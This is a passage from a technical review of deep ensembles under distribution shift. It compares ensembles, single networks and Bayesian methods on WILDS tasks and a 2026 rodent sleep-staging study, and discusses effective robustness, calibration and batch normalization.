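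The result changes if averaging can't help in distribution. Suppose the extra features never mislead there, and both models fail on the same 5% of images because these are too blurred. Each model and the ensemble then score 95% in distribution. Under shift, the same share of images is blurred, and each feature misleads independently on 30% of the unblurred images. Each model scores 66.5%, but the ensemble scores 86.5%. If both members are on the trend, the ensemble has 20 points of effective robustness.

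This is the best theoretical case for a robust ensemble, but it holds only if the members rely on different features that don't fail on the same images. Networks trained on the same data may not differ enough in this way, even if they have different architectures. That may be why mixing architectures showed no visible advantage in the 2022 test.

Different training data should make this kind of diversity more likely. According to Wortsman and colleagues, Mustafa and colleagues compared an ensemble of 15 models trained on one dataset with an ensemble of a similar number of models pretrained on different datasets. The second ensemble was 0.8 to 1.6 points more accurate on four ImageNet shifts. Part of that gain could come from higher accuracy on ImageNet itself, so it doesn't show that averaging put the ensemble further above the trend than its members.

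## Ensembles under real-world shifts, 2021 to 2026

On data from real applications, ensembles of image networks are usually much more accurate under shift than their members, while ensembles of fine-tuned language models are hardly more accurate. In-distribution accuracy accounts for nearly all of the gain in most of the few cases where this can be checked. The main exception is a 2026 study of sleep recordings, in which ensembles of one type of network scored two to three points higher under shift than single models with the same in-distribution accuracy.

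### Six tasks from WILDS

Seligmann and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks and Bayesian methods on six of the ten WILDS datasets. Four of the tasks are to estimate an area's wealth from satellite images of Africa (PovertyMap), identify 182 animal species at new camera-trap sites (iWildCam), classify buildings and land use in satellite images from years not covered in training (FMoW), and recognise which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells in new experimental batches received (RxRx1). The other two are to detect toxic comments (CivilComments) and predict new reviewers' star ratings (Amazon).

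The researchers trained only the PovertyMap networks from random parameters. For the other tasks, they fine-tuned networks that had already been trained on other data. They fine-tuned image networks pretrained on ImageNet for 12 to 90 epochs, and DistilBERT, a small language model, for three or five epochs. Ensembles had four members on CivilComments and five on the other tasks.

These are the results under shift. A negative signed calibration error means overconfidence.

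| Task | Network | Score | Single | Ensemble | Signed error, single | Signed error, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap | ResNet-18 | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.487 | 0.520 | −0.382 | −0.283 |
| iWildCam | ResNet-50 | Macro F1 | 28.0% | 31.2% | −0.140 | −0.015 |
| FMoW | DenseNet-121 | Accuracy, worst region | 31.0% | 34.2% | −0.526 | −0.271 |
| RxRx1 | ResNet-50 | Accuracy | 8.3% | 12.2% | −0.262 | −0.061 |
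| CivilComments | DistilBERT | Accuracy, worst group | 42.0% | 41.9% | −0.353 | −0.349 |
| Amazon | DistilBERT | Accuracy, reviewer at the 10th percentile | 45.3% | 45.3% | −0.067 | −0.058 |

(Macro F1 gives rare species as much weight as common ones. The signed errors are for the worst region on FMoW, the worst group on CivilComments and all reviewers on Amazon. PovertyMap predicts a number instead of a class, so its error compares the stated confidence intervals with how often they contain the right answer.)

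The ensembles of image classifiers clearly outperform single models. On PovertyMap, the gain in correlation is smaller than the 95% margin of error, which is about 0.075 for each correlation. On FMoW, the ensemble raises accuracy by 5.1 points over all regions, from 51.8% to 56.9%, but by only 3.2 points in the worst region.

Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues had also tested ensembles on WILDS in an earlier study, *Laplace Redux* (2021). They argued for the Laplace approximation as an alternative that needs less computation. It takes one trained network and uses the curvature of its training loss to fit a Gaussian distribution over its parameters. They found it competitive with ensembles and other popular methods. According to Seligmann and colleagues, Daxberger's team built both the ensembles and the Laplace approximations from the trained networks that the creators of WILDS had released.

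Seligmann and colleagues trained their own networks, and their version of the Laplace approximation reached only about 21% accuracy in the worst region of FMoW. They think Daxberger and colleagues got better results on FMoW mainly because they used released networks. How an ensemble compares with a method that needs less compute can therefore depend on the networks both start from.

### Why the language models gained nothing

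Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the DistilBERT ensembles failed because all members started from the same pretrained parameters and converged to the same minimum of the training loss. The scores fit this explanation. Averaging reduced NLL under shift only from 0.815 to 0.800 on Amazon, but from 7.20 to 5.68 on RxRx1.

A shared starting point can't fully explain why ensembling helped DistilBERT less than the image networks. The members of each fine-tuned image ensemble also started from one pretrained network and differed at first only in a new, random last layer, yet averaging them helped a lot. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference either, because the researchers updated the parameters about 84,000 times on CivilComments and 97,000 times on iWildCam. They attribute the difference to the task and the architecture. Another possibility is that DistilBERT's learning rate,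 which was 3 to 10 times lower than that of the fine-tuned image networks, kept its ensemble members closer together. DistilBERT was also the only language model they tested, so others might benefit from ensembling.

Applying Bayes by Backprop to only the last layer of a single DistilBERT network worked much better than ensembling. Bayes by Backprop is a form of variational inference that learns a mean and a variance for each parameter. It raised accuracy from 42.0% to 53.7% in the worst group on CivilComments, and from 45.3% to 52.7% for the 10th-percentile reviewer on Amazon.

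### Lower confidence and better calibration

Signed calibration error is accuracy minus mean confidence, so we can calculate how much each contributes to an ensemble's improvement. On shifted RxRx1 images, the single network has 8.3% accuracy and 34.5% mean confidence, while the ensemble has 12.2% accuracy and 18.3% mean confidence. The ensemble's calibration error is 20.1 points closer to zero, with 16.2 points from lower confidence and 3.9 from higher accuracy.

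In one case, ensembling lowered confidence too much. SWAG, one of the Bayesian methods, samples several parameter settings from around the end of a single training run and averages their predictions. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, a single SWAG model had a signed error of −0.012, close to perfect. An ensemble of SWAG models was more accurate (72.8% against 69.6%) but clearly underconfident, with a signed error of +0.082. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that ensembles are usually less confident than single models but "not automatically better calibrated".

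On RxRx1, the ensemble was already much better calibrated than the single network in distribution, so its better calibration under shift isn't evidence of effective robustness. The ensemble's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.066 in distribution and 0.071 under shift, against 0.232 and 0.262 for the single network.

### Tumour slides and batch normalization

Seligmann and colleagues also tested some methods on Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task with slides from a new hospital, but left this dataset out of their main comparison. They found that much of the accuracy loss came from batch normalization, which image networks commonly use to shift and rescale the values passing between layers. It uses the mean and variance of the current minibatch during training, but at test time it normally uses running averages of these statistics collected during training.

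Slides from the new hospital look different, so the averages from training no longer fit them and the later layers receive values on the wrong scale. Using the statistics of each test batch instead eliminated the gap between in-distribution and shifted accuracy, along with most of the variation between training runs. This method doesn't require retraining the network, but the test images must come in batches that represent the new hospital.

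Batch normalization may also help explain why Camelyon17 has no reliable linear trend, because two networks with equal in-distribution accuracy could react very differently to unsuitable normalization averages. The best models on the benchmark's public leaderboard either have no batch normalization or use extensive data augmentation. That fits the earlier finding that strong augmentation reduces the spread in shifted accuracy, though neither observation is a direct test of this explanation.

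If every member of an ensemble normalizes new slides with unsuitable averages, combining their predictions won't correct the fault. Changing one setting in a single network may then help more than training four more networks.

### Do the gains on WILDS exceed the trend?

Seligmann and colleagues report accuracy in distribution and under shift for many methods on RxRx1 and Amazon. They did not fit baseline trends, but these results are enough for a rough test.

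On RxRx1, ten of the single-network versions reached at least 3% accuracy. They include the ordinary network, several Bayesian variants and the same variant with different settings. A line through their accuracies on the probit scale is approximately

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = -0.314 + 0.862\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{in-distribution accuracy})$$

The ensemble's in-distribution accuracy is 15.6%, or −1.011 on the probit scale. The line predicts 11.8% accuracy under shift (−1.186 on the probit scale), and the ensemble scores 12.2%. Its effective robustness is therefore about 0.4 points, while its relative robustness is 3.9 points.

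Even the ensemble's 0.4-point gap above the line is doubtful, because the most accurate single model reached only 11.0% in distribution and the line has to extend well beyond the data. One of the ten single models also lies slightly farther below the line than the ensemble lies above it. A simpler comparison shows no advantage for the ensemble, which keeps 78% of its accuracy under shift, while the ordinary network keeps 79%.

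On Amazon, the ordinary network's accuracy, averaged over all reviews, is 67.8% in distribution and 65.5% under shift. The Bayes by Backprop network scores 73.0% and 69.5%. A straight line through these two points predicts that the ensemble, with 68.2% accuracy in distribution, will score 65.8% under shift. It scores 65.9%. An ensemble of Bayes by Backprop networks scores 74.6% in distribution and 70.9% under shift, where the line predicts 70.7%. Both differences from the predictions are too small to distinguish from chance.

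iWildCam looks at first like an extraordinary success for ensembles. The published table gives the deep ensemble 75.2% accuracy both on the in-distribution validation images and at the new sites, while a single network falls from 81.3% to 70.8%. Taken literally, the ensemble loses nothing to the shift. But it would also be six points worse than a single network in distribution, which is hard to believe. Five of the six ensemble rows nearly repeat their shifted results in the in-distribution table, including the NLL and calibration scores, so the researchers probably evaluated or copied the wrong set of images.

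The sixth row looks normal. It describes an ensemble of networks that each have a Laplace approximation on the last layer, and a single SWAG model happens to match it closely:

| iWildCam | Accuracy, in distribution | Accuracy, shifted | Macro F1, in distribution | Macro F1, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG, one training run | 83.2% | 73.3% | 49.1% | 30.2% |
| Ensemble with Laplace approximation | 83.6% | 73.9% | 48.9% | 30.4% |

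The ensemble shows almost no extra robustness on either score. This is only one pair, and SWAG also averages several predictions, although all from one training run.

The other WILDS results don't allow even this much. Seligmann and colleagues give no in-distribution scores for FMoW or CivilComments, and the main CivilComments score is in any case accuracy in the worst demographic group. They give both scores for PovertyMap, but these are correlations with wide margins, and nobody in this literature has established a trend for correlations.

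The trend lines that Miller and colleagues fitted to FMoW and iWildCam are not a safe substitute baseline. On iWildCam, pretrained models follow a linear trend much more closely than other models do, so a baseline has to use models with similar pretraining. Seligmann and colleagues also used test-batch statistics for normalization in all their networks, which could put even their single models above a line fitted to networks that use running averages.

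### Sleep stages in mice and rats

In the sleep study, *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) used networks to classify each four-second window of a rodent's three brain and muscle signals as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. They trained on 169 day-long recordings of ordinary mice and tested on 36 more from the same source. The shifted data were 28 recordings of mice with narcolepsy and four smaller sets from outside laboratories, including one of mutant mice and one of rats. The outside laboratories also recorded one of the three signals differently.

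They used two architectures: U-Sleep, which is purely convolutional, and CNN-GRU, which adds a recurrent layer to follow the signal over time. Each ensemble had ten members drawn from a pool of 20. Several methods that need only one training run happen to match the ensembles' in-distribution accuracy. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the parameters from the end of training into one network. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds noise to training and averages the predictions of 30 snapshots. Variational gradient descent (VGD) trains a network to tolerate small random changes to its parameters and averages its predictions over 30 such changes.

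| Architecture | Model | Accuracy, in distribution | Accuracy, shifted | Brier, in distribution | Brier, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep | Single network | 93.8% ± 1.7 | 84.6% ± 3.5 | 0.094 | 0.242 |
| | SWA | 95.3% ± 0.4 | 85.8% ± 3.1 | 0.071 | 0.217 |
| | SGLD | 95.4% ± 0.0 | 86.8% ± 1.1 | 0.072 | 0.194 |
| | Deep ensemble | 95.4% ± 0.2 | 89.0% ± 1.2 | 0.070 | 0.162 |
| CNN-GRU | Single network | 94.6% ± 0.2 | 86.4% ± 1.4 | 0.081 | 0.215 |
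| | VGD | 95.2% ± 0.3 | 87.9% ± 0.5 | 0.074 | 0.188 |
| | Deep ensemble | 95.1% ± 0.1 | 88.0% ± 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.187 |

(The shifted figures are averages over the five sets. The margins are 95% intervals. Those for the ensembles are too narrow because the ensembles share members.)

With U-Sleep, the ensemble is 3.2 points more accurate under shift than SWA and 2.2 points more accurate than SGLD, although all three are equally accurate in distribution. The lead over SGLD is larger than the combined margin of about 1.6 points, while the lead over SWA is about equal to its combined margin of 3.3. The Brier scores show the same pattern. This is better evidence of effective robustness than anything in the WILDS results.

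Averaging improved U-Sleep's Brier score by about 0.024 in distribution and 0.080 under shift, so by the variance formula for that score, the members' disagreement more than tripled. A rough line through the six methods that use one training run has a slope of about 1.4, which would predict a gain of only 0.034 under shift. The margins for SWA also show that U-Sleep networks with almost equal accuracy in distribution differed widely under shift, so averaging had more individual failures to correct.

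The CNN-GRU results are less favourable to ensembles. VGD matches the ensemble on all four scores with a single training run. Combining ten SWA networks raised in-distribution accuracy from 95.4% to 95.5% but left shifted accuracy about the same, at 85.8% compared with 85.9% for one SWA network. The ordinary ensemble's shifted accuracy was higher, at 88.0%. Among these models, in-distribution accuracy predicts shifted accuracy poorly, so it provides no reliable baseline for measuring effective robustness.

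The study also lacks the most useful control, a larger single network tested under shift. Sørensen and colleagues tried wider networks when choosing their architectures, but compared them only on in-distribution validation data, where extra width made little difference. The shifted average also weights a set of four recordings the same as the set of 28 from narcoleptic mice, so a few animals could change it a lot.

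Spindle, another single model, also does surprisingly well under shift. This older method combines a convolutional network with a model of how sleep stages follow one another. It scored 94.2% in distribution, below the CNN-GRU ensemble, and 88.6% under shift, slightly above it. Its inventors published it together with four of the five shifted sets, so its design may suit those recordings especially well. Even so, a model's design can evidently matter as much here as averaging.

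Spindle's probabilities were much worse, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.089 under shift. The U-Sleep ensemble had an ECE of 0.047, compared with 0.077 for a single network and 0.072 for a single network with temperature scaling. The ensemble had this advantage under shift even though it was slightly worse calibrated in distribution. Temperature scaling, which rescales the network's confidence by one constant, therefore doesn't reproduce the ensemble's benefit. With CNN-GRU, the ensemble's advantage was much smaller, 0.066 against 0.071.

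The U-Sleep ensemble's uncertainty estimates were also better at identifying which of its predictions were likely to be wrong. If a person reviewed the most uncertain windows first, the error rate among the rest, averaged over all possible amounts of review, would be 2.7% for the ensemble and 5.4% for a single network. But the ensemble was no better than a single network at finding windows on which two human scorers disagreed, probably because many of those windows are inherently ambiguous.
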